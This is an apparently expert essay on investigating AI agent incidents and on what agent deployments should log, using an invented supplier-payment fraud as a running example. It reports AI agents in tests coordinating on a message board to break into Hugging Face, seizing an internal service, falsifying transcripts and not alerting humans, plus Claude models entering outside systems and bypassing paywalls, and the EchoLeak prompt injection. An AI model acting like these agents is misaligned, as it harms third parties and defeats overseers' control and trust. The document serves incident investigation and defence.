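The answer to the seventh question comes closest to a finding of cause. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program by using a known weakness. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat, and found one another as a result, usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI's figures fit this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

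The association is strong, but neither report describes rerunning the test without the impossible tasks. Agents with impossible tasks presumably also worked longer, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work.

The agents also joined the attack partly because of a false belief. They had already worked out answers that the automatic scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly expected it to check how they had got them, and many joined hoping to learn how the scoring worked. If they had known there was no such check, most would probably have submitted their answers and had little reason to attack anyone. Of 100 agents that joined at the peak, the analysis tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as seeking to help other agents. These tags are based only on the agents' written reasoning, and the investigators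 had no time to check them in detail.

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. At most six considered alerting a person, and none did. Some wrote that they had no way to do so. It would be worth testing whether agents would alert someone if they had a reporting channel.

### Finding out what was missing

The investigators' best method was to check whether their transcripts were complete. The message board was a separate record of the same events, so if the transcripts were complete, a message picked at random from the board should appear in one of them, at the point where an agent wrote it.

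| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI chose them | Messages traced to the agent that wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | By searching for signs of the intrusion | Not yet tested |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | As before | 3 of 15 about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | By adding every agent whose transcript mentioned the board | 99 of 100 |

OpenAI repeated the second check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts used for the first two drafts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, even though it had picked them because they looked important. In the final check, the investigators traced 93 of the 100 messages to the exact action behind them and six more only to an agent. Given the sample size, the transcripts in this check could contain about 86% to 97% of what the agents did on the board.

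The larger set changed the findings. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages was a project stage, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. A company could run the same check after the supplier payment by drawing 100 payments at random from its bank statement and looking for the run that prepared each one.

### Weak points in the evidence

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for single actions. The investigators had to reconstruct these times to establish which agent had influenced which, and they had only 20 exact times to check them against. They also don't know why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, though they suspect that something outside the runs stopped them. The attack had already faded when Hugging Face shut out the remaining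 agents on 13 July, so it isn't clear how much further it would have gone.

Agents had also falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, though the falsifications the investigators found were only small, obvious tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two reports conflict unless they refer to different logs.

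About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so neither the investigators nor OpenAI's own researchers could query it. This was sensible containment, but it meant that investigators could not test counterfactuals by rerunning the model, for example after changing one message that an agent had read before it joined the attack.

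The investigation's most awkward weakness is that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, did most of the analysis. The investigators delegated it because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the agent analysing this did not spell out that it was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too concerning.

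Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they can't rule it out. The NTSB keeps manufacturers out of its analysis, but in this investigation a version of a model under investigation did most of the analysis. Repeating the main searches with another developer's model would have been a useful check, although OpenAI would have had to let that model read its confidential transcripts.

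### Warnings before the attack

The human side of the story comes from OpenAI alone.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the agents' tests and their message board; on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
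| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service, and rebuilt it; leaders in charge of incident response missed the significance of the agents' messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents with the attack |

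The advice of 27 June may not have been a but-for cause of the attack, even though it looks like the obvious human error. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started in July on a rebuilt service, and OpenAI had erased the earlier messages. Stopping the June run would have prevented the attack only if it had also led someone to work out why agents were writing to each other. An investigator using CAST would first ask why the on-call staff thought the run could continue, which OpenAI doesn't explain.

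The decision to resume testing on 7 July easily passes the but-for test, since these agents would not have attacked anyone if they were not being tested. Nearly every decision to start something also passes, so a narrower question is whether it mattered that OpenAI resumed without software monitoring the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had such monitors, but had used them mainly on its staff's coding agents and less on research.

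The May sighting may matter most. The research model was in training while agents had access to the earlier message board, and OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs that produced the model. If someone had acted on what the internal team saw, the model might never have learned to look for other agents. This possibility is plausible but untested, and it falls within what the outside inquiry had agreed not to examine.

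### Would OpenAI's safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its public products "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". It had switched off many of these safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. OpenAI offers three pieces of evidence for this counterfactual claim.

OpenAI reports that its filters for dangerous hacking would have flagged the agents' output. This is easy to believe, because the test consisted of hacking. The filters would have flagged even agents that were doing exactly as instructed, so OpenAI couldn't have run the test properly with the filters on.

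OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, the instructions and scaffold of its programming product, Codex, cut models' tendency to break into systems outside the task to under 1% of its previous level. It doesn't say which models it tested. The agents in the incident also influenced each other, since one started the message board and others joined when they came across it. If joining fell by the same proportion, fewer than 12 of the 1,200 agents would remain, but we can't tell from a rate for single agents whether a group that small could start the incident again.

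The third piece of evidence comes from OpenAI's test of a model that reviews risky tool calls before they run. The model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested, but the transcripts were of runs that had already happened. Blocking the first dangerous action in a live run would have changed the rest of the run, and these agents were unusually persistent at getting round obstacles.

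So the claim is reasonable as reassurance to customers, who use the models with safeguards on. It is less useful for explaining what caused this incident, because turning on every safeguard would have changed what was being tested.

OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is easier to test than the first, because a monitor that only raises alarms has no effect on a run before the first alarm. Applying it to the old transcripts in order can therefore show when that alarm would have come. However, OpenAI improved its searches for this kind of behaviour after the incident. If the monitor benefited from those improvements, its success here doesn't show that a version built in June would have detected anything. OpenAI also doesn't report a false alarm rate, which matters when tens of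 thousands of agents are practising hacking.

An alarm can prevent an attack only if someone acts on it. Suppose there was a 95% chance of an alarm in time, a 50% chance that staff would then stop the tests, and a 90% chance that stopping them would be enough. The monitor would then have had a 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.90, or about 43%, chance of preventing the attack. These figures are invented, but the staff's response is also the least certain step in reality, because in June an alarm did go off, staff traced it to the message board, and the run continued. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. That rule may make more difference than the monitor. OpenAI could measure its effect by staging incidents without telling the people on call which alarms are real.

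### Companies that investigate themselves

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. None of the incidents would have happened without that mistake. Anthropic also had trouble with missing transcripts.

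Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Both companies discovered gaps in the evidence they had collected while preparing to share it with outsiders.

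Anthropic also ran a counterfactual test of whether Claude attacked real systems because it mistook them for a simulation. If so, Claude should have held back when the setting was plainly real. Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. The mistaken belief is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, Claude may not have believed the edits, and failure rates from many edited and unedited runs would be better evidence.

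Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers milder behaviour. In some cases Claude bypassed a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and in others it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judges that the real-world effects were minimal. It withholds the organisations' names and some details, partly because they asked it to. This is reasonable, but it means readers have to rely on Anthropic's own account of how serious each case was.

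### Two sides of one event

The victim of an agent and the agent's operator usually each have records that the other lacks. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files that its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its response to the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation, so the two companies made the match faster than either could have alone.

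*AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a smaller case from the target's side. It reports three events in October 2026 during an alignment evaluation involving Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff but reached no private data. A website's owner is well placed to establish what requests arrived and what information left, but it is the party running the agents that knows what they were told to do and whether anybody was watching. An agent instructed to probe the site and an agent that reached it while looking something up can send identical requests, but their operators would need to fix different things.

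Outsiders can also investigate without either side's help. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects reports on agents' activity on the public internet. One from October 2026 describes what may be agents searching old newspapers. No company could redact that report, but it lists the model and operator as unknown.

### Was the inquiry independent?

| Investigation | Who chose the questions | Who supplied the evidence | Who controlled the text |
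|---|---|---|---|
| Accident board | The board | The board's own collection, with the manufacturer's help | The board |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Both sides, by agreement | OpenAI | The investigators, apart from what OpenAI removed |
| Anthropic on its own models | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Transluce | Transluce | Public traces | Transluce |

One could object that this was not a real investigation, because OpenAI, whose conduct was at issue, helped choose the questions, selected the evidence and could cut parts of the report. Wijk and colleagues also admit that they knew their work might discourage other companies from calling in outsiders, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction.

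The investigators accepted the agreement for practical reasons. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and it wants companies that volunteer information about incidents to suffer less for doing so. OpenAI had invited the investigators in, and if they had refused, the public would have had only OpenAI's account. They stand by their conclusions, and the agreement let them publish its scope and main terms, so readers can take these into account when judging the result. OpenAI also brought them back twice and gave them more data after they reported that what they had was incomplete.

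The terms seem to have done little damage to the report's account of the agents' behaviour. The report describes hundreds of agents joining an attack that they often recognised as out of scope, and it includes a measure of its missing data. Readers can't tell whether someone softened a sentence, but a company trying to bury the story would hardly have allowed these details to be published. The objection is much stronger for the account of what the humans did. No outsider has published an examination of the warnings in May and June, the decision to resume on 7 July or the gap in monitoring, and OpenAI chose what to disclose about all three.

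Later terms for investigators may be better. The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* reports that METR will investigate Anthropic's incidents with access to additional transcripts and to employees who can discuss confidential information. Investigators could use these interviews to learn what decisions people made, if the agreed questions cover those decisions.

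## What an agent deployment should record and preserve

Investigators can test an explanation only against evidence that somebody kept, and a company has to choose what to keep before it knows what will go wrong. It can start from the questions they would ask. In slides on preparing for AI incidents, Amazon Web Services (2026) recommends a reference card that links each important business function to those questions, the log that would answer each one, and the search that would find it. For the supplier payment, the card might look like this:

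| Question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Who could have stopped the payment at each moment? | The permission settings in force and every change to them |
| What did the agent have to go on? | The complete text the model received at each step |
| What did the agent do? | Each tool call and its result |
| Did the model or the scaffold introduce the error? | The model's raw output, and the command that actually ran |
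| What did the clerk have to go on? | The form as it appeared on the screen, and for how long |
| Why did the clerk have only 20 seconds? | The quota, who set it and when |
| What would have happened with one thing changed? | No log can answer this; the company needs a way to run the agent again |

If the company can't fill in the second column, it has found a gap it can still close. The NTSB found such a gap only after the Philadelphia crash, when it had to infer whether the driver had switched on the car's speed control.

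### What the agent did and what it saw

Many companies would have a log of the supplier payment something like this:

- 10:02:11: agent opened email from supplier
- 10:02:19: agent opened invoice
- 10:02:31: agent filled in payment form, account ending 4471
- 10:02:33: agent passed form to clerk
- 10:02:51: clerk approved payment

Every line of the log is accurate, but the log fits several possible causes, and an engineer would fix each one differently. The agent may have copied the number from the email, or from its own saved notes, where an earlier forgery had put it. The scaffold may have shortened the email and cut off a warning that the sender was new. The email may also have contained hidden text addressed to AI systems.

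Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, lists three questions that ordinary logging leaves open: what input the model received, why it picked a particular tool, and whose authority it acted under. A company can answer the first and third by keeping better records, but records can only narrow down the possible causes of a tool choice.

Investigators can't safely reconstruct the model's input from the original documents. Someone may have deleted an email, or the scaffold may have converted it to plain text, trimmed it, or replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary. The company should save the text exactly as the scaffold sent it to the model. Darinor recommends doing this in the scaffold, which handles every input before the model receives it and every tool call before it runs. That is the right place to start, but sometimes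 the scaffold is at fault. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* examined commands that changed between the model and the computer. A log made before the change would not show it, so the tools should also keep their own record of the commands they receive.

What the agent saw can determine how an incident is classified. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA), and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It defines an *SI control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term the government now prefers for AI, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls,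 independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). If an attacker directed the agent through instructions planted in its input, which is called *prompt injection*, the action counts as instructed and falls outside this definition.

An agent that obeyed hidden instructions in an email could leave the same five-line log as an agent that invented an account number, but only the agent that invented the number might have caused a control incident. The forged email in the supplier payment is harder to classify because it contained a false statement and may not have contained any instructions for the agent, so an investigator would have to read it to decide.

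### Factors in the system, the context and the agent

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the possible causes of an agent incident into three categories and links them to the records needed to test them. It draws on human-factors methods from fields such as aviation, which trace an accident from an organisation's practices to an individual's error.

| Category | What it covers | Example from the supplier payment | Main records |
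|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), the scaffold | Nothing told the agent to compare new account numbers with the register | System documentation, logs of changes, logs from each part of the scaffold |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the information the agent uses or needs | The forged email | User prompts, outside information, the versions and state of the tools |
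| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act | The agent took the email as proof of a new account | The model's inputs, reasoning text and actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean flaws visible in the agent's output or behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person. To use the category, an investigator needs to know what the agent saw, because the payment form looks the same whether or not the old account number was in the agent's context. If the number was there, the agent may have overlooked it, which would be a failure of observation. Otherwise, the more likely failure was deciding not to open the register.

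Naming the error doesn't establish its cause. "The agent failed to observe the old number", like "the driver was overreliant", mostly redescribes what happened. Ezell and colleagues treat such labels as hypotheses.

Their main worked example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025 and Microsoft then fixed. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Ezell and colleagues could establish from public information that Copilot's scaffold had neither filtered out the malicious input nor stopped the harmful output, but not whether Copilot had misidentified the hidden commands as the user's own or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Marking text from outside senders more clearly might correct the first fault but would do little about the second. To determine which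 fault occurred and whether Microsoft's patch was adequate, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning text, and a history of changes to Copilot's defences.

Ezell and colleagues mention other incidents in which different records would have been most useful. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, had combined to cause this. A developer with a log of the changes and a way to undo them could test them in different combinations. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations after a change to its system prompt. Dated copies of the prompt would provide most of the evidence needed to explain this. In a third incident, a user asked an agent to connect to another computer on his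 network and walked away, and the agent altered the machine until it stopped working. A list of commands would show how the agent did the damage, but not what access the user had given it or that nobody was watching.

Their recommendations separate what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep and provide to investigators on request. The report would include the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings such as temperature, basic information about the tools, and redacted logs. The company would keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every part of the scaffold, the history of changes, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. This division is sensible because prompts and reasoning text often contain personal or confidential information that investigators need and the public doesn't.

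### What to record about the machine

*OpenTelemetry* is an open standard for recording what software does. It divides a job into *spans*. Each span covers one operation, such as a call to a model, and records its start time, its end time and a link to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI set standard names for the details of these operations, so that one company's tools can read another's records. The table compares these conventions, as of late 2025, with what an investigator needs.

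| Record | OpenTelemetry's conventions in late 2025 |
|---|---|
| The full assembled input | Covered (messages, system instructions and tool definitions), but off unless someone switches it on |
| Model and scaffold versions | Names of the model requested and the model that answered; a general field for software versions |
| Sampling settings | Covered, including temperature and seed |
| Tool calls with results | Tool names covered; arguments and results off unless someone switches them on |
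| Retrieved documents | An identifier for the data source |
| Changes to memory | No dedicated field |
| Links between agents | Covered by linked spans and identifiers for agents and conversations |
| Synchronised times | Start and end times, as accurate as each machine's clock |
| Whose authority each action used | A general field for the user's identity, but none for the permission used |

By default, OpenTelemetry doesn't record the contents that matter most to an investigator, because prompts are long and often sensitive. A company that installs a standard tool and changes nothing may therefore get only model and tool names, timings and token counts, which is about the same information as the five-line log. *A Dashboard Shows You the Agent. It Doesn’t Prove the Change* (Lee, 2026) also reports that GitLab, a software-development platform, can now show sessions by outside agents such as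 Codex, but that capturing them requires setup and audit storage is off by default. Many monitoring tools save only a fraction of runs, so a company that keeps one in ten at random will probably have no record of the run that lost the money.

A model's public name often doesn't identify its version, because a provider may point the same name at a newer model. The company should save the exact version identifier and a *hash* of the scaffold's code and settings. A hash is a short string computed from the files, and it changes if any of them does. It doesn't show what changed, so the company must also keep the files.

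The Cloud Security Alliance's minimum list of records includes prompts, outputs, tool calls and the queries an agent sends to its document retrieval system. The query alone won't be enough, because the same query may return different passages after someone edits the document collection. The company also needs the passages that were returned, or a saved version of the collection as it was when the agent searched it.

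An agent's *memory* is the notes it keeps from one session to the next. The deployment should record each change to these notes, including the old value, the new value, the step that made the change and the source of the information. If a forged email put a false number in the notes in March and this led to a loss in June, an investigator would find nothing suspicious in the run that made the payment, but could use the record to trace the number to the email.

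The clocks also have to agree. The payment log combines times from the mail server, the scaffold and the clerk's browser. If the browser's clock is 15 seconds fast, the log would show that the clerk spent 33 seconds with the form instead of 18. METR and Redwood's investigators had a worse problem at OpenAI, where the transcripts had no times for individual actions. Numbering the events in order helps within one machine, but to establish which agent influenced another, investigators need synchronised clocks or messages that carry an identifier from sender to receiver.

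The agent's authority to act is the easiest item to record incorrectly. Agents often act through a person's login, so the bank's records may show that the clerk entered a payment that the agent prepared. Ezell and colleagues ask for a record of how the agent gained access to each tool, for example with the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it created for itself. The record should also show who granted the permission, for what task, and whether it was still supposed to apply.

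### What to record about the people

Ezell and colleagues' list has no entry for a person who approves the agent's work. A typical approval record contains only a name, a time and the word "approved". This shows that the clerk could have stopped the payment, but it gives almost no information about how practical that was. The next table lists what an investigator would want, with invented entries for the supplier payment.

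| Record | What it might show |
|---|---|
| The screen as displayed | The new account number, and no sign of the old one |
| How long it was in view, and what else the clerk opened | 18 seconds; neither the email nor the register |
| The choices on offer and the effort each took | One click to approve, three more screens to reject |
| Warnings, including earlier ones | None on this form; 40 false alarms that week |
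| Edits and overrides | None |
| Workload | The 212th payment of the day, against a quota of 20 seconds each |
| The clerk's other decisions | Two rejections in the last 1,000 payments |

The company should save what appeared on the screen as well as the data behind it, because the data may include a warning that the clerk couldn't see below the edge of the window. The company can take a screenshot, or it can save the version of the form, the data in it, the window size and the scroll position, and redraw the screen later.

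A deployment should record workload separately because workload changes what counts as normal behaviour. Anthropic's testers, for example, refused a dangerous command less often late in a session. An investigator who doesn't know how many payments the clerk had already handled could choose the wrong people for a substitution test.

None of this proves that the clerk read the account number, because a browser can record that a form was in view while the clerk was looking elsewhere. The Mach-E's software could similarly mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road. A first impression that the clerk recorded before seeing the agent's work would be better evidence.

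One reasonable objection is that such records amount to surveillance. An employer could use them to discipline slow clerks, and clerks who expected that might open the register for a second with every payment just to leave a trace. The records would then be less useful as evidence and unpleasant to work under. A company can reduce the problem by recording only the approval screen and keeping the data out of performance reviews. Accident boards leave blame out of their reports for a similar reason.

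The record should also cover managers' decisions and what they knew when they made them. For the supplier payment, that includes who set the quota, what fraud warnings the company had received, and whether anyone had complained about the time limit. According to Johnson, the federal guidance calls for executives to be more personally involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. A dated note of what they knew and why they made their decision would take minutes to write. If OpenAI's on-call staff had written one in June, it would be better evidence of why they let the test run continue than anyone's memory after the attack.

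### Black boxes in robots and cars

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and other autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. Many cars already had event data recorders. UN Regulation No. 157, the source of the two model drivers described earlier, requires cars that keep themselves in lane to have an additional device, a *data storage system for automated driving*.

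| | Ethical black box | Event data recorder, US rules | Data storage system for automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | What the robot sensed, what its controller decided, and what it told its motors to do | Speed, braking, seat belts, airbags and the force of the crash | When the automation went on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, when the driver overrode it, and serious failures |
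| How much it keeps | A continuous record | Seconds around a crash | At least 2,500 events, meant to cover six months of use |
| What it is best at showing | Why the machine acted | How the car hit something | Whether the person or the machine was in control |

The event data recorder used in cars is the most common of the three models but the worst one for agents. It relies on the jolt of a crash to trigger it to save the last few seconds of data and discard the rest. US regulators adopted a rule in December 2024 that lengthens the pre-crash record from 5 seconds to 20. A payment to a forger produces no such signal, and the company may learn of it only weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money. An agent's recorder therefore has to keep data without waiting for a trigger.

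The automated-driving recorder is a much better model, and agents have no standard equivalent. The recorder stores very little, but it stores enough to establish whether the driver or the system was in control, which is what investigators ask first. Control can also pass back and forth between a person and an agent during a job, and a company could keep a list of every mode change, approval, rejection and override for years at almost no cost.

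Winfield and Jirotka's design is the closest overall to what an agent deployment requires, because it records what the machine perceived as well as what it did. Its method of recording decisions works less well for language models. In a conventionally programmed robot, "turn left because of an obstacle" can be a value in the software that the recorder copies, but a language model has no such value, and its written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. The closest substitute is to save the input and a copy of the model so that an investigator can run it again.

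### What no log contains

A model's output can vary from one day to the next, so even a perfect log describes only one of many possible results. Microsoft concludes from this variation that the root cause of a harmful output "is not a line of code", which is too strong, since faulty scaffold code can ruin a run whatever the model does. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, finds that existing frameworks for responding to incidents don't deal adequately with AI decisions whose reasons nobody can observe, and it adds observability as a criterion for evaluating systems. Better observation helps, but an investigator who wants to know what difference the email made has to run the agent without it. A company has to prepare several things in advance to make that possible.

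The first is the model itself, in a form that somebody can query. Ezell and colleagues recommend giving investigators of severe incidents secure access to the same model version and runtime environment. A company that rents a hosted model can't make its own copy, so it depends on the provider, and providers retire old models. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That helps, but investigators can't query stored weights without suitable hardware and the right software. OpenAI, for instance, still had the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack, but not in a form that investigators could query.

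An organisation should also preserve the agent's surroundings. The abstract of a NIST workshop presentation (2026) lists what to inventory before an incident: models, training data, agents' chains of tools, and *vector stores*, which are databases searched by similarity of meaning. For the supplier payment, the company would need saved states of the register, the mailbox and the agent's memory, plus a stand-in for the bank. The best time to save these states is just before the agent does something irreversible.

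Some good security practices make evidence harder to preserve. The federal guidance recommends running agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, so that they can't leave messages for one another. But discarding a machine after use also discards the state that investigators would need to restore, unless the company saves a copy first. Stopping an agent mid-task causes a similar problem, and Amazon Web Services warns that it can corrupt downstream systems. When agents are attacking someone, the company should stop them at once and accept the loss of evidence. In ordinary work, it can save a copy as part of the shutdown procedure. The guidance also recommends routing agents' network access through a monitored gateway, which gives investigators a record from outside the agent's machine.

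The company also needs a replay certificate, which it can produce by testing routine work. Suppose it restores 50 saved payment runs to the moment before the agent filled in the form and reruns them without changes. If 46 produce the same form as before, the agreement rate is 92%, with a 95% interval of roughly 81% to 97%. The four mismatches are worth examining because they may come from randomness in the model or from something the company forgot to save.

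The company also has to do unedited control runs while the model is still available. It could keep 30 test payments, five of them forged, and run each one 20 times whenever the model, its instructions or the scaffold changes. These 600 runs would show how often each version copied a forged account number onto the form. Investigators would then know whether the failure was typical of the model, even if the provider had since retired it. Only a replay of the real case could show how the model would have behaved with that exact email.

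### Rehearsing an investigation

The federal guidance tells organisations to run incident response and reporting drills, set severity scores for incidents and near-misses, and give affected outsiders a way to report what they saw. Its fifth practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. It places this in the "respond" stage, after preparation and detection, but most of the evidence described here won't exist by then unless somebody arranged for it earlier. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it says some of its practices may suit companies that deploy such agents. Standards for ordinary deployments are less settled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for further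 work.

A drill for evidence differs from a drill for containment. Amazon Web Services suggests simulating a scenario against the most valuable business function and having analysts retrieve the evidence. For the payments office, this might take one afternoon:

1. Someone picks a payment from six weeks ago at random and tells the team to treat it as forged.
2. The team has to produce the text the model received, the source of the account number, the screen the clerk saw, and the settings in force.
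3. It then has to restore the run to the moment before the agent filled in the form, and run it again with nothing changed.
4. Someone outside the team writes down each question it couldn't answer, and why.

The random choice matters because a team that picks its own example will pick one with good records. The exercise also tests whether the recorders work. A specification could not have revealed that the BlueCruise module in San Antonio would record nothing. For general computer logs, Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* describes an August 2026 document with two self-assessments, one for the design of a logging plan and one for whether the plan works in practice. Companies are more likely to skip the second.

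Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues have proposed a more elaborate rehearsal for robots, in which volunteers play the victim, the witnesses and the investigators of a staged accident. Its advantage is that it includes human testimony. A payments company could include testimony too, by asking a clerk about an approval from last week and comparing the answer with the recording.

### What each kind of evidence settles in the supplier payment

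| Question | Bare action log | Full record | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which account number was on the form? | Settles it | Settles it | None needed |
| Did the agent open the supplier register? | Settles it, if every tool call is in the log | Settles it | None needed |
| Where did the forged number come from? | No | Usually settles it | Replay, if the number appeared in two places |
| Did the scaffold alter the agent's command? | No | Settles it, if the tool kept its own record | Replay with the scaffold repaired shows whether this mattered |
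| What could the clerk see, and for how long? | Only the time of approval | Settles it | None needed |
| Did the clerk read the account number? | No | Rarely | The clerk's testimony |
| Would an instruction to check the register have kept the forged number off the form? | No | No | Replay gives a rate |
| Would this clerk have rejected a form that showed the old number? | No | No | A trial with other clerks gives a rate |
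| Would a phone call have exposed the forgery? | No | No | Ask the supplier who answers that phone |

The full record is enough to answer most questions about what happened, but not any of the three about what would have happened. It still helps with those three, because it lets investigators restore the saved state and give other clerks the same form.

In the third row, the forged number might appear both in the email and in the agent's notes from an earlier session. Either source might have been enough, so investigators can't tell from the record which one the agent used. They would have to rerun the agent without each source in turn, then without both. If the forged number still reaches the form when either source is missing but not when both are, neither source was a but-for cause, and the company has to fix both.

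### Choosing what to keep

Storage costs less than companies may expect, at least for text. Each input to the model repeats the history so far, so saving every input in full stores the early material repeatedly. Companies can save money by storing each new piece once, with a list of the pieces in each input and a hash to confirm that the reassembled text is identical to the original.

Suppose an office makes 500 payments a day. The agent takes 20 steps per payment, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of about four bytes each. Per payment, the added pieces total 20 × 2,000 = 40,000 tokens, while the full inputs total 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, and the machine copies are the sizes assumed here, keeping the records of a year's payments would cost as follows.

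| What the company saves | Per payment | Per year | Monthly cost of a full year's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new piece of text once | 0.16 MB | 29 GB | $0.60 |
| The whole input at every step | 1.7 MB | 307 GB | $6 |
| Files that changed on the agent's machine | 20 MB | 3.7 TB | $73 |
| A complete copy of the machine | 10 GB | 1,825 TB | $36,500 |

Cost doesn't justify discarding the text in an office like this one, but it is a good reason not to copy the whole machine for every payment. Reading the records costs much more than storing them. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models in tests because there is so much data. This is less of a problem for an investigator, since a known loss points to a particular run.

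Privacy is a stronger reason to keep less. Invoices and emails contain other people's details, and a store of every prompt is attractive to thieves. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, extending it when an incident needs investigation, and keeping logs for longer where harm is more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases. If a company can't keep everything, it could protect its records in this order:

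1. The log of modes, permissions, versions, approvals and overrides, which is small and contains little private text.
2. Anything nobody can obtain again, such as web pages, messages from outside, memory before a change, and the screen the approver saw.
3. The model's inputs and outputs for every run that sent money, deleted data or did something else irreversible.
4. Saved states from just before the most expensive of those actions.
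5. Complete records of a random sample of ordinary runs.

The last item is worth keeping even though nothing went wrong in most of those runs. Without it, an investigator who finds that the agent skipped the register before the loss can't tell whether it always did so or only that day. The company should look at the agent's instructions if it always skipped the register, and at what was different about the email if it did so only that day. Recording ten ordinary payments a day, picked at random, would be enough to tell.

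## Whether the record can be trusted and obtained

Suppose the company in the supplier payment example kept a full record showing that the clerk approved a payment to the account ending 4471. Whether an investigator can rely on that entry depends on four properties, and a record can have any of them without the others.

| Property | What it means | How the payment record could lack it |
|---|---|---|
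| Completeness | Every relevant event is in the record | The agent opened the supplier register, but the scaffold never logged the call |
| Integrity | Nobody has altered the record since it was written | After the loss, a manager changes the clerk's viewing time from 18 seconds to 48 |
| Authenticity | The record was true when written | The software released the payment after a timeout and logged this as the clerk's approval |
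| Availability | Someone other than the owner can obtain the record | The company blames the clerk but won't let the clerk see the log |

Security engineers often use "authenticity" for proof of who wrote a record. A record can be authentic in their sense and still be false.

Most of the available technology protects the integrity of the record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent logs, guarantees that nobody can secretly change the events it receives, but it explicitly does not guarantee that it receives every event.

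### How a hash chain works

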